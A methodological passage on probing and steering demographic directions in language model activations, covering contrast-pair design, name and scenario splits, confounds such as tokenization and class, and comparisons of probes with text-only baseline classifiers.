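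The colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race on résumés can also signal other attributes. They paired Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory, matching them roughly on region and academic standing. They acknowledge that a college may still signal prestige, region or academic focus. Morehouse also signals gender because, unlike Emory, it is a men's college.

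In longer texts, nobody can list every possible difference in advance, and a word count helps. Desimone and Alonso Alemany score each phrase *w* by how much more often it occurs in one group's texts than in the other's:

score(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | group of interest) / P(*w* | control group) ].

A score of zero means the phrase is equally common on both sides. They designed the score to measure bias in stories, but it can also test a contrast set. The researcher should first remove phrases that belong to the cue itself, just as they exclude words such as "cane" or "sign language". Any phrase that still scores high reflects a difference the researcher did not intend. To see how large a score chance can produce, they also split their texts at random. The resulting scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5, and they ignored any score smaller than that.

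**Length and token alignment.** If one name takes one token and its partner takes three, every later word is two positions further along in the second prompt. A token-by-token subtraction then compares different words. Averaging over each prompt or using only the last token avoids this, but the names still differ in length. Of the roughly half a million names that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, so names that match in length for one model may not for another.

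Matching pairs on token count does not remove the effect under study. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, which tested older models, An and Rudinger still found strong differences between demographic groups after controlling for token count. Differences by token count also remained after they controlled for demographic group, so both need attention.

Filling slots in a template produces small grammatical errors, such as "a 80-year-old" or "a Asian applicant". These errors tend to affect only some fillers, so they are easy to overlook and do not cancel when the two sides of a pair are compared. One can rewrite the template so that no article precedes the slot, or list the correct article with each filler. Having a model correct the grammar is riskier because it may change other words.

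**Plausibility of the combination.** Crossing every attribute with every other creates some people who cannot exist. Tamkin and colleagues removed cases such as "a 90-year-old child". Less absurd combinations are harder to judge. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models six pain cases, each with patients of four races and both sexes. One case is a sickle cell crisis. Sickle cell disease is far more common in people of African descent, so a model may react to a White patient in that case because the combination is unusual. Dropping such a scenario loses little. If it matters to the study, its results should be reported separately. The decision to drop or keep it must apply to both groups.

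Swapping one name for another changes the activations even in a perfect contrast pair, so the control is a pair whose names both suggest the same group, such as Lakesha and Tanisha.

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, shows why a control of this kind is needed. Kong changed the name in short professional profiles and measured the effect on a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. Swapping names changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for swapping invented strings and 1.5% for swapping numerals. A large score change after a name swap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is responding to race or gender. The comparison is rough, because each condition had only five swap pairs and the templates partly differed, and Kong warns that the control swaps may not be socially neutral.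 Swapping two names from the same group is a closer control, since the text still contains a recognisable name in the same place.

With 20 names per group, a researcher can measure the distance within a group by splitting the Black-associated names at random into two sets of ten, averaging the activations for each set, and taking the distance between the averages. The same calculation with ten Black-associated and ten White-associated names gives the distance between groups. Both comparisons use ten names per set because averages over fewer names are noisier and lie further apart by chance. If, over many random draws, the distance between groups is hardly larger than the distance within one, the contrast set mostly measures variation among individual names.

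This control requires more than one name per group. Young and Matthews used two and found that one model's apparent shift came from a single reference name, Greg Baker. Two names are enough to reveal such a problem, but too few to average out its effect.

Studies of written output often use a different baseline. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares résumé summaries produced for different names with summaries produced for the same name under different random seeds, the numbers that determine which words the model happens to pick. Summaries overlapped slightly less across names than across seeds. Variation across seeds is the right baseline for output, but not for activations on a fixed prompt. The model has not picked any words at that point, so a second run gives practically the same activations, and every name swap would look like a large effect against a baseline of almost zero.

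### Splitting by scenario and by name

Suppose 20 names from each of two groups and 40 scenarios pass the checks. Pairing every name with every scenario gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 prompts, but these contain only 40 independent scenarios and 40 names, each used 40 times. Kong's audit has the same structure on a larger scale. Its 55,440 tests combine 33 professions, 120 name pairs and 14 templates, and Kong cautions that they are "not 55,440 independent samples".

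A probe has to be trained on some prompts and tested on others. To make the test a real one, the researcher sets aside 10 scenarios and 5 names from each group before any training. Every prompt then falls into one of four blocks:

| | 30 training scenarios | 10 unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **30 training names (15 per group)** | 900 prompts: train | 300 prompts: set aside |
| **10 unseen names (5 per group)** | 300 prompts: set aside | 100 prompts: test |

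The 600 mixed prompts stay out of training and the main result because each shares either its name or its scenario with the training data. Excluding them is wasteful, but they can help diagnose the probe afterwards. A probe that does well on familiar names in new scenarios but badly on new names in familiar scenarios has learned the names.

Suppose the researcher instead picks 100 test prompts at random from all 1,600. One of them puts Lakesha in a loan application. Lakesha appears in 39 other prompts, and about 37 of those will be in the training data. The probe can therefore do well by recognising the 40 names and the group that goes with each, without any general information about race. With 2,048 weights, as for Gemma 2B, it has more than enough freedom to do this, and it could probably do it even for meaningless groups. The researcher can easily test this by assigning the 40 names to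 two groups at random, keeping the assignment the same in every scenario, and training the probe again. If the probe still scores high on the random split, recognising names is enough to do well on that split. On unseen names, the score should fall to about 50%.

Reusing scenarios is less harmful in a fully crossed set, where each scenario occurs equally often with both groups and so doesn't help predict the label. But it still hides whether the probe works in contexts it was not trained on. Reuse can be much more harmful in role-played conversations, because topics may correlate with groups.

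Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split. Lakisha and Lakesha should count as one name, and two loan scenarios that differ only in the amount should count as one scenario. An original text should stay with all its rewrites. Choosing the best layer requires a separate set of names and scenarios, held out from the training block.

The test block has 100 prompts but only ten names. If the probe gets one name wrong in every scenario, accuracy drops by ten points. At 90% accuracy, treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 points. If the probe gets either all of a name's prompts right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only ten results, and the margin is closer to 19 points. The researcher can get a better estimate by dividing the scenarios into four sets of 10 and each group's names into four sets of 5, then repeating the procedure for all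 16 combinations. This tests every prompt exactly once, using a probe trained on neither its name nor its scenario. To calculate the margin of error, the researcher can follow Kong and resample whole names or whole scenarios rather than single prompts.

Testing a probe on unseen names does not rule out a difference that runs through the entire list. Nayeem and Rafiei measured the gap between single-token and split names on half of their pairs and used it to predict the gap on the other half. Subtracting the prediction removed 73% to 97% of the gap, depending on the task. If most White-associated names in a contrast set are single tokens and most Black-associated names are not, a probe that detects tokenization will pass the test on unseen names. Spelling can cause the same problem. Kong predicted each name's effect on the function words of a query (such as "who" and "is") from the other 59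 names. Short letter sequences explained 12.8% of the variation, and race and gender labels together explained 10.9%.

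## Computing a direction from the pairs

Once the pairs have passed their checks, the researcher decides where in the model to read activations, how to combine them into one direction, and how to score new text with it. These decisions affect how well the direction separates the groups, but what it represents depends mainly on the pairs.

### From prompts to scores

1. Choose a token to read. The usual choice is the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its activations from the entire text. It should be the same token in both texts of a pair, such as the end of "Answer:".
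2. Choose a layer, or save several and pick one later using names and scenarios held out for that purpose.
3. Run both texts of every training pair through the model and save the activations at that token and layer.
4. Compute the direction with one of the formulas below and scale it to length 1.
5. Score each held-out prompt by multiplying its activations by the matching numbers in the direction and adding up the results. A cutoff halfway between the two groups' average training scores turns the score into a prediction.

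A researcher can use the scores to classify single prompts or to check which text in a pair scores higher. Ranking pairs is easier because both texts share a scenario, so its effect on the scores largely cancels. If loan applications score higher than job applications regardless of who applies, a direction could rank nearly every pair correctly and still misclassify many single prompts. A study that plans to use its direction on real data, which has no pairs, should therefore report the result for single prompts.

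Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that reading the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum over all tokens. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which probes for race and ethnicity, instead averages the final-layer activations over all tokens. This average includes the tokens of the cue itself, so it may depend more on the cue's spelling.

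Sadeghi and Becker fixed the layer in advance, at about 44% of the way through each of three models. A later sweep over ten depths showed that this choice barely reduced detection. Choosing the layer where the groups lie furthest apart is riskier. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name through the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B. The length of the average difference between Black-associated and White-associated names grew from almost 0 to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

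Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying a demographic signal. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth between those layers may reflect larger activations. Dividing the difference by the activations' average length makes layers easier to compare. In their within-group control, pairs of names from the same racial group gave a much smaller difference, with or without this division.

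### Three formulas

For pair *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the activations for the text with the White-associated name and *b*ᵢ those for the text with the Black-associated name. With *n* pairs, the difference of means is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ *b*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ).

Because the two forms are equal, shuffling the partners within the set does not change the direction. Pairing is still useful because it makes both averages cover the same scenarios. The unit direction is *u* = *d*/‖*d*‖, where ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. The score of a prompt with activations *h* is *u* · *h*.

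A logistic probe estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the first group:

P(first group | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *c*))).

Fitting finds the weights *w* and constant *c* that give the correct groups the highest probability, usually with a penalty λ‖*w*‖² to keep the weights small. The direction is *w*/‖*w*‖.

The third method takes the first principal component of the paired differences δᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. This is the unit vector *v* that makes

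Σ (*v* · δᵢ)²

as large as possible. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) uses this approach to find a gender direction in four open models, then checks it by predicting the gender associated with first names.

Standard software for principal components first subtracts the average of the δᵢ, which is the difference between groups that the researcher wants. The component then describes how the pairs vary around that difference. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing model behaviour through activations, includes a variant that avoids this. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both texts' activations and analyses the two sets of results together, so their average is already zero. Because *v* and −*v* fit equally well, *EasySteer* also flips the sign if the first group scores lower on average.

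### The contrast fixes the meaning

The contrast within the pairs determines what the direction represents, because none of these formulas refers to race. Pairs that swap one group for another give a group direction, while a different contrast gives a different kind of direction, even when the texts are about the same groups.

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used pairs built from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the model has to pick who forgot about it. One text in the pair ends with the letter for the 58-year-old, the stereotyped answer, and the other ends with the letter for "Not enough information". Both ages appear in both texts, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes most of what they encode about age and leaves a direction for biased answering.

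Li and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each of BBQ's 11 categories, such as age, religion and nationality, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Every similarity exceeded 0.9. They conclude that the model represents fairness in much the same way across categories. But in every category, one text in each pair picks a person and the other declines to, so the shared direction could represent declining to answer. The last token is also the answer letter, which differs within each pair. The letter's effect cancels only if each letter is the stereotyped answer equally often.

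The direction did help to reduce bias. When Li and colleagues added it only where a separate classifier detected bias, Llama2-13B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 48.6% to 74.0%. Adding it to every question raised accuracy to only 52.8%, so most of the gain depended on the classifier. A reimplementation could get the sign wrong, because the published formula subtracts unbiased activations from biased ones, which gives a vector pointing towards bias, while the text describes a vector pointing away from it.

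### When a race direction includes class

Group swaps can also give a direction with more than one meaning. Suppose a model's activations consisted of just two numbers. The first rises with how strongly a name suggests a White person, and the second with the social class it suggests. The names on a White-associated list average 2 higher on the first number than those on a Black-associated list, and 1.5 higher on the second. The difference of means is (2, 1.5), its length is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). Every name's score is therefore

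score = 0.8 × race + 0.6 × class.

If two Black-associated names differ only in class, by 1.5, their scores differ by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, more than a third of the 2.5 that separates the two lists. A researcher who calls this a race direction would report that class difference as a racial one.

Adding more pairs from the same lists does not remove the class component. If the paired differences vary with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, the standard error of the average is 0.2 with 25 pairs and 0.02 with 2,500, so the estimate just gets closer to (2, 1.5). Li and colleagues found that raising the number of examples per category from 10 to 100 left accuracy at about 65.4%. This stability shows that the sample is large enough for that contrast, but it does not show that they chose the right contrast.

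As with tokenization, testing on unseen names from the same lists doesn't reveal the problem. The mixed direction even does better on this test than a pure race direction, (1, 0), because class helps to distinguish these particular lists. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mixed direction classifies about 89% of names correctly, and the pure race direction 84%.

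To fix this, the researcher can build a second pair of lists that differ in race but have the same average class. The Black-associated list could include names like Jalen and Nia alongside DaShawn and Tanisha, and the White-associated list would cover the same range of class. The difference of means becomes (2, 0) and the unit direction (1, 0), so a change in class alone no longer changes the score. If the spread stays the same, the pure direction still classifies 84% of these names correctly, while the mixed one drops to 79%. The researcher could also keep the old pairs and add an equal number in which the Black-associated name is 1.5 higher in class, since the average of (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5) is also (2, 0).

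A real model has no coordinate labelled "class", so researchers cannot read the 0.6 off the direction. But they can check for a class component with the control names from the cue audit, which share a race and differ in class. If those names' scores rise with class, the direction mixes race and class.

### When the formulas disagree

The three formulas give the same direction when the groups differ in the same way in every pair and the activations within each group spread equally in all directions. All three would then give (0.8, 0.6) for the original lists in the example, so changing the formula would not remove the class component.

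The principal component and the difference of means give different directions when the pairs differ strongly but inconsistently. Suppose a third number measures how common a name is. In half of the pairs the White-associated name is 4 higher, and in the other half it is 4 lower. These differences average to zero, so they don't affect the difference of means. But the principal component depends on the squared differences, and 4² = 16 is larger than the 2.5² = 6.25 from race. It therefore captures how common the names are instead of race.

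The logistic probe produces a different direction from the difference of means when some coordinates vary more within groups than others. It gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within a group, because they separate the groups more reliably. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ within groups before taking the difference of means has a similar effect, changing the weight on coordinate *j* in the original units from *d*ⱼ to *d*ⱼ/σⱼ².

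In the example, suppose race has a spread of 1. If class has a spread of 3, its weight falls from 1.5 to 1.5/9, or about 0.17, while the weight for race is 2, so the direction measures almost only race. If class has a spread of 0.5, its weight rises to 1.5/0.25 = 6, and the direction mostly measures class. Scaling can therefore improve classification while making the direction a worse measure of the intended attribute. It also stops a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the score.

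Coordinates in real activations are also correlated, and a fuller correction takes this into account. Sadeghi and Becker use the formula

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ *d*,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within groups and *I* is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the correction for spread and correlation grows, and with enough data the result approaches the Fisher discriminant, the direction with the highest ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. A logistic probe aims at the same direction if both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance.

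This correction can put weight on a coordinate where the groups do not differ. Suppose the group means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 0 on the second, and each scenario adds the same random amount to both coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the scenario's effect, so the best probe is proportional to (1, −1), while the difference of means is (2, 0). The probe's weights are the best for predicting the group, but only the difference of means shows how the groups' average activations differ.

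With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts, many directions separate the training texts perfectly, and the penalty largely determines which one the probe learns. A strong penalty moves a logistic probe's direction towards the difference of means if the groups are of equal size. However, the same penalty can have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so they set the penalty strength λ relative to that variance.

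Logistic regression and the difference of means sometimes give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic directions for honesty and compassion that closely matched the difference of means at every layer. The two classes of responses formed well-separated clusters.

### How the simple methods perform

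*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection score below is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. To test steering, the researchers used the direction to steer the model's replies toward the concept, and a language model rated the replies from 0 to 2.

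| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |
| Principal component of differences between random texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

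A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many features, which researchers then label. It did worse than the difference of means on both tasks. Neither version of principal components in the table used matched pairs, so their low detection scores are not evidence against the formula above. One version paired texts at random, so many of its differences were between two texts of the same kind. Even the best detection scores are only slightly above the 0.914 reached by word counts alone, the text-only baseline.

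Sadeghi and Becker's newer comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They varied λ across its full range rather than comparing two fixed directions, and compared steering effects at equal disruption to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best at a moderate λ, scoring 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best at a λ closer to the difference of means than the one that was best for detection. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

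The two studies therefore agree that a good probe can be a poor direction for interventions, but disagree on how well the difference of means detects a concept. This may be because they tested different concepts. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge differs from unrelated text in an obvious way, while true answers vary widely among themselves, which makes the correction for spread more valuable. Demographic pairs may be more like true answers, since a name changes the activations only slightly while the scenarios change them a lot. But neither study tested demographic attributes, so it makes sense to compute both directions and report how similar they are.

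The difference of means does not always steer best. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction from principal components switched a small Qwen model from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the difference of means at the same strength.

### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

All the methods so far take the group labels as given, but a model may not associate every text with its labelled group. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, let the model's answers decide how much each text counts. They gave eight open models sentences containing gender stereotypes and asked which gender each sentence described. Half of the sentences had neutral terms in place of words like "she". For each prompt *x*, they added up the probabilities of female words as the next token and subtracted those of male words:

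*s*(*x*) = P(female words) − P(male words).

Prompts with a score above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 the male set, and the rest the neutral set. The researchers subtracted the neutral set's average activation from all activations, then took a weighted average of each gendered set, giving more weight to prompts with scores further from zero. The direction is the female average minus the male average, after scaling both to length 1. They chose the layer where the direction's scores on held-out prompts least often had the opposite sign to *s*(*x*), with larger errors counting more, and excluded the 5% of layers closest to the output.

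On held-out prompts, scores along this weighted direction correlated with *s*(*x*) at 0.85 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for the ordinary difference of means. The weighted direction had the higher correlation in six models and tied in two. Removing it from the activations reduced gender skew in Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 0.65 to 0.32, whereas removing the ordinary difference of means reduced it only to 0.60. In Ministral-8B, removing the ordinary difference of means worked slightly better.

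The correlations somewhat overstate how well the weighted method works, because it predicts the same quantity that was used to set its weights. They show that the direction follows the model's stated judgement about gender. This is useful for studying the model's associations, but the method may not work for a model that seldom names a group. OLMo-2, for example, never identified a user as Black from dialect, so its answers would provide little basis for the weights.

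Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) provide a more independent check in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. In four models, a first name's score along a gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of babies given that name who were girls. They also computed race directions twice, once from dialect texts and once from texts people wrote from the perspective of different racial identities. In the three models where both directions came from the same layer, the cosine similarities between them were 0.68, 0.70 and 0.84.

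Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the two sources clearly share something. But directions with a similarity of 0.7 or 0.8 can still differ substantially in meaning. The mixed direction (0.8, 0.6), for example, has a similarity of 0.8 to the pure race direction, even though more than a third of the gap between the lists comes from class.

### More than two groups, and combinations of attributes

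With three or more groups, the researcher can compute a difference of means for every pair. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which studies search models, does this for male, female and neutral versions of documents. If all three comparisons use the same documents, the male–female difference equals the male–neutral difference minus the female–neutral one. Three groups therefore give at most two independent directions, and *k* groups give at most *k* − 1.

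*Tracing the Latent Threads* instead trains a single probe with one set of weights for each racial or ethnic group:

P(group *g* | *h*) = exp(*w*_g · *h* + *c*_g) / Σ exp(*w*_k · *h* + *c*_k),

where the sum runs over all groups *k*. Each *w*_g serves as a direction for its group, but adding the same vector to every *w* leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between them have a fixed meaning. The directions can also change when the researcher adds or removes a group. A "Black" direction from a set with two groups may not match one from a set with five.

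*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) tests whether the effects of combined attributes add up, using a model's answers rather than its activations. It compares how a profile with two features shifts the answers with how each feature shifts them alone. The combined shift had a similarity of 0.94 to the sum of the two separate shifts and 0.96 to whichever single shift matched it better. These similarities are limited evidence, because even an unrelated feature scored 0.84 and picking the better of two single shifts raises the single-shift score. The combined shift was also typically only 0.59 times as long as the sum, which is clearer evidence that the effects did not simply add up.

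In activations, the researcher can check this by computing the race difference separately for women's and men's names:

*d*(women) = mean(White women) − mean(Black women)

*d*(men) = mean(White men) − mean(Black men).

If the race directions computed from male and female names differ no more than those computed from two random halves of the names within one gender, one direction can serve both. If they differ more, a direction computed from Connor and Jamal may miss part of what separates Emily from Lakesha, and averaging the two directions would hide this. The researcher should report both directions or treat them together as a subspace. Nguyen and Tan instead found their larger race subspace through a search that swaps activations between prompts.

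## Testing whether a probe reads more than the wording

A probe that separates two groups on unseen text may depend only on the words that signal the group. For example, Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, has an internal "user model" that covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Two years later, a simple classifier with no access to the model did about as well as their probes on the same kind of conversations.

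### Role-played users and their probes

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of each conversation. In a typical instruction, they described the user as male, asked for creative topics, and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." For age, education and socioeconomic status, they also let the user state the attribute outright. The resulting 13,900 conversations averaged 7.5 turns.

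| Attribute | Groups | Conversations | Topics | GPT-4 agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 171 | 88% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 101 | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or more | 4,500 | 158 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 109 | 95% |

To check the labels, the team had GPT-4 guess each user's attribute from the conversation. Most of the disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The team gives no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine it unless the user stated it. They also had GPT-4 look for attributes that nobody had assigned, in case, for example, male users kept shopping for luxury cars. It found such attributes in at most 1.3% of conversations.

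These checks can catch text that contradicts its label, but not text that makes the label too obvious. If GPT-4 can tell a user's gender 93% of the time, the wording contains plenty of cues for a probe to pick up.

The dataset originally had a non-binary group. Chen and colleagues dropped it because both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

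They then trained logistic probes at every layer on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. These probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The "control" probes, meant for steering, used the activations at the last token of the user's final message and were 91% to 96% accurate. Each score comes from the layer that did best on the test conversations, so it is probably slightly high.

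Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence because, in the first layers, the last token's activations contain little information from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if only information about the wording reached that token.

### Steering and the user study

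Chen and colleagues also tested whether their probes could change the model's replies. They wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, while the researchers pushed its activations towards opposite groups, and GPT-4 judged which reply suited which group. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right on all 30 questions for age and education, 28 for gender and 29 for socioeconomic status. With the reading probes, it was right on only 24 to 28 out of 30, even though those probes were better at classification.

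Some of the effects were not obvious. The model normally offered both direct and connecting flights from Los Angeles to Hawaii, but after being pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. These directions can therefore change replies, but that doesn't show that the model had already inferred anything about a user, because a direction learned from words like "dress" could also push replies towards dresses.

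The team then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They rated their wish to see the readings in future at 6.11 out of 7, although five found seeing them uncomfortable. Nearly half noticed biased replies. When one participant set socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut a 10-day trip to the Maldives to 8 days.

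After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Always guessing "adult, college or more, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming the two participants over 35 were under 65. The 78% therefore isn't good evidence that the probes had picked up anything about these particular people.

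Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues found that, among the six women who had longer chats, the probes misclassified three as men. One asked for camping ideas, one mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one wrote "I don't own any dresses". A classifier based on words would make the same mistakes, but the model's representations may also contain the same stereotypes. When the dashboard showed one man as female, the chatbot was also suggesting dresses to him. The same words could have caused both errors, so the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

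Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Without further training, the reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where chance is 0.5. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because no model wrote the comments to reveal a gender. The result still needs to be compared with that of a word-based classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments. Neplenbroek and colleagues found much weaker results on real chats.

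### A classifier without the model

Garg (2026) made this comparison for the synthetic conversations in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained a logistic classifier on counts of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. The counts were scaled by TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words that occur in most texts. The classifier learned one weight per count, as a linear probe learns one per activation.

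| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text floor (95% interval) | Floor, Llama-2-Chat text only | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | – | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

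Every reading probe falls within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe is below the floor. The classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's turns (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the role-played users write. The comparison isn't exact because the probes and the classifier were tested on somewhat different texts. Garg made a new split of the released conversations and reports at least 2,900 conversations per attribute, while Chen and colleagues list 2,400 for gender.

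For age, the word-based classifier matched the labels in 98% of conversations, while GPT-4 matched them in only 88%. Unlike GPT-4, the classifier was trained on the labels, so it could learn how the generators distinguished a child from an adolescent. It could also learn patterns in the generators' wording that have nothing to do with age.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user's attributes. The conversations reveal those attributes by design, so a probe would be expected to score high whether or not the model represents them internally. A better test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

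### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To compare scores from different datasets, Garg places each one between two reference points. The floor here is the text floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the text classifier, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for Chen's conversations and set it to 1. With the rounded figures from the table, the reading probes score

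gender: (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

education: (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.01 / 0.03 = −0.33.

Garg's published values are 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education. Rounding can explain the differences. A floor reported as 0.97 could be between 0.965 and 0.975, and a probe score reported as 0.96 could be between 0.955 and 0.965, so the normalized score for education could be between −0.80 and 0. For gender, the range is 0.13 to 0.35.

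The normalized scores are unstable because they are divided by the headroom, which is very small. A change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes the normalized score by about 0.13 for gender and 0.33 for education. Sampling error matters even more than rounding. If the floor for gender is at the top of its interval, 0.94, the probe's normalized score is 0. If it is at the bottom, 0.89, the score is 0.45. The scores of 0.27 and −0.24 are therefore too imprecise to show that Llama-2 represents gender better than education. Garg doesn't draw that conclusion, and relies on the raw comparison for these probes.

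The measure is more stable when there is more headroom. Garg found a floor of 0.61, measured as the share of variation explained, for probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from their names. A probe on the larger Llama-2-70B had scored 0.91, so it recovered 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77 of the headroom. Changing that probe's score by 0.01 changes the result by less than 0.03.

Setting the ceiling to 1 is convenient but can be badly wrong. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six models for gender, race, religion and age. When every text had an explicit demographic marker, all 24 probes scored 1.000. When only 30% of the texts did, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

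The measure here is again how often a random text from one group outscores a random text from the other. Both texts have a marker in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of such pairs, and exactly one has a marker in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A perfect classifier ranks all of these correctly if unmarked texts score in the middle. In the remaining 49%, neither text contains any information, so the classifier can only guess. The ceiling is therefore

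0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755.

A score of 0.72 is close to the best possible here, which is 0.755 rather than 1. It is still weak evidence about the model, because a classifier with a list of the markers could also reach 0.755, so no probe could outscore it. Hai and Li say that perfect scores on marked texts show only that the activations contain information about surface markers. Having a model paraphrase the marked texts hardly helped. The markers remained, and the scores stayed at 0.98 or above.

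### How much a text floor can settle

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, as Garg points out. A probe that beats the floor has beaten a simple text classifier trained on limited data. Its lead comes from what the model learned in training or worked out from the input. For many purposes that is the interesting part, but the size of the lead depends on how good the text classifier is.

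The floor set by a text classifier also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a 2026 comparison of probes across models, the floor for detecting toxic text was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The probe and the text classifier should therefore train on the same texts. A more sophisticated text classifier does not always set a higher floor. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), word counts identified the type of thinking a question required with 73% accuracy, while sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries from a separate language model, reached 62%. Trying several classifiers and reporting the best result is safer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this with single words, word pairs, character sequences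 and text length alone.

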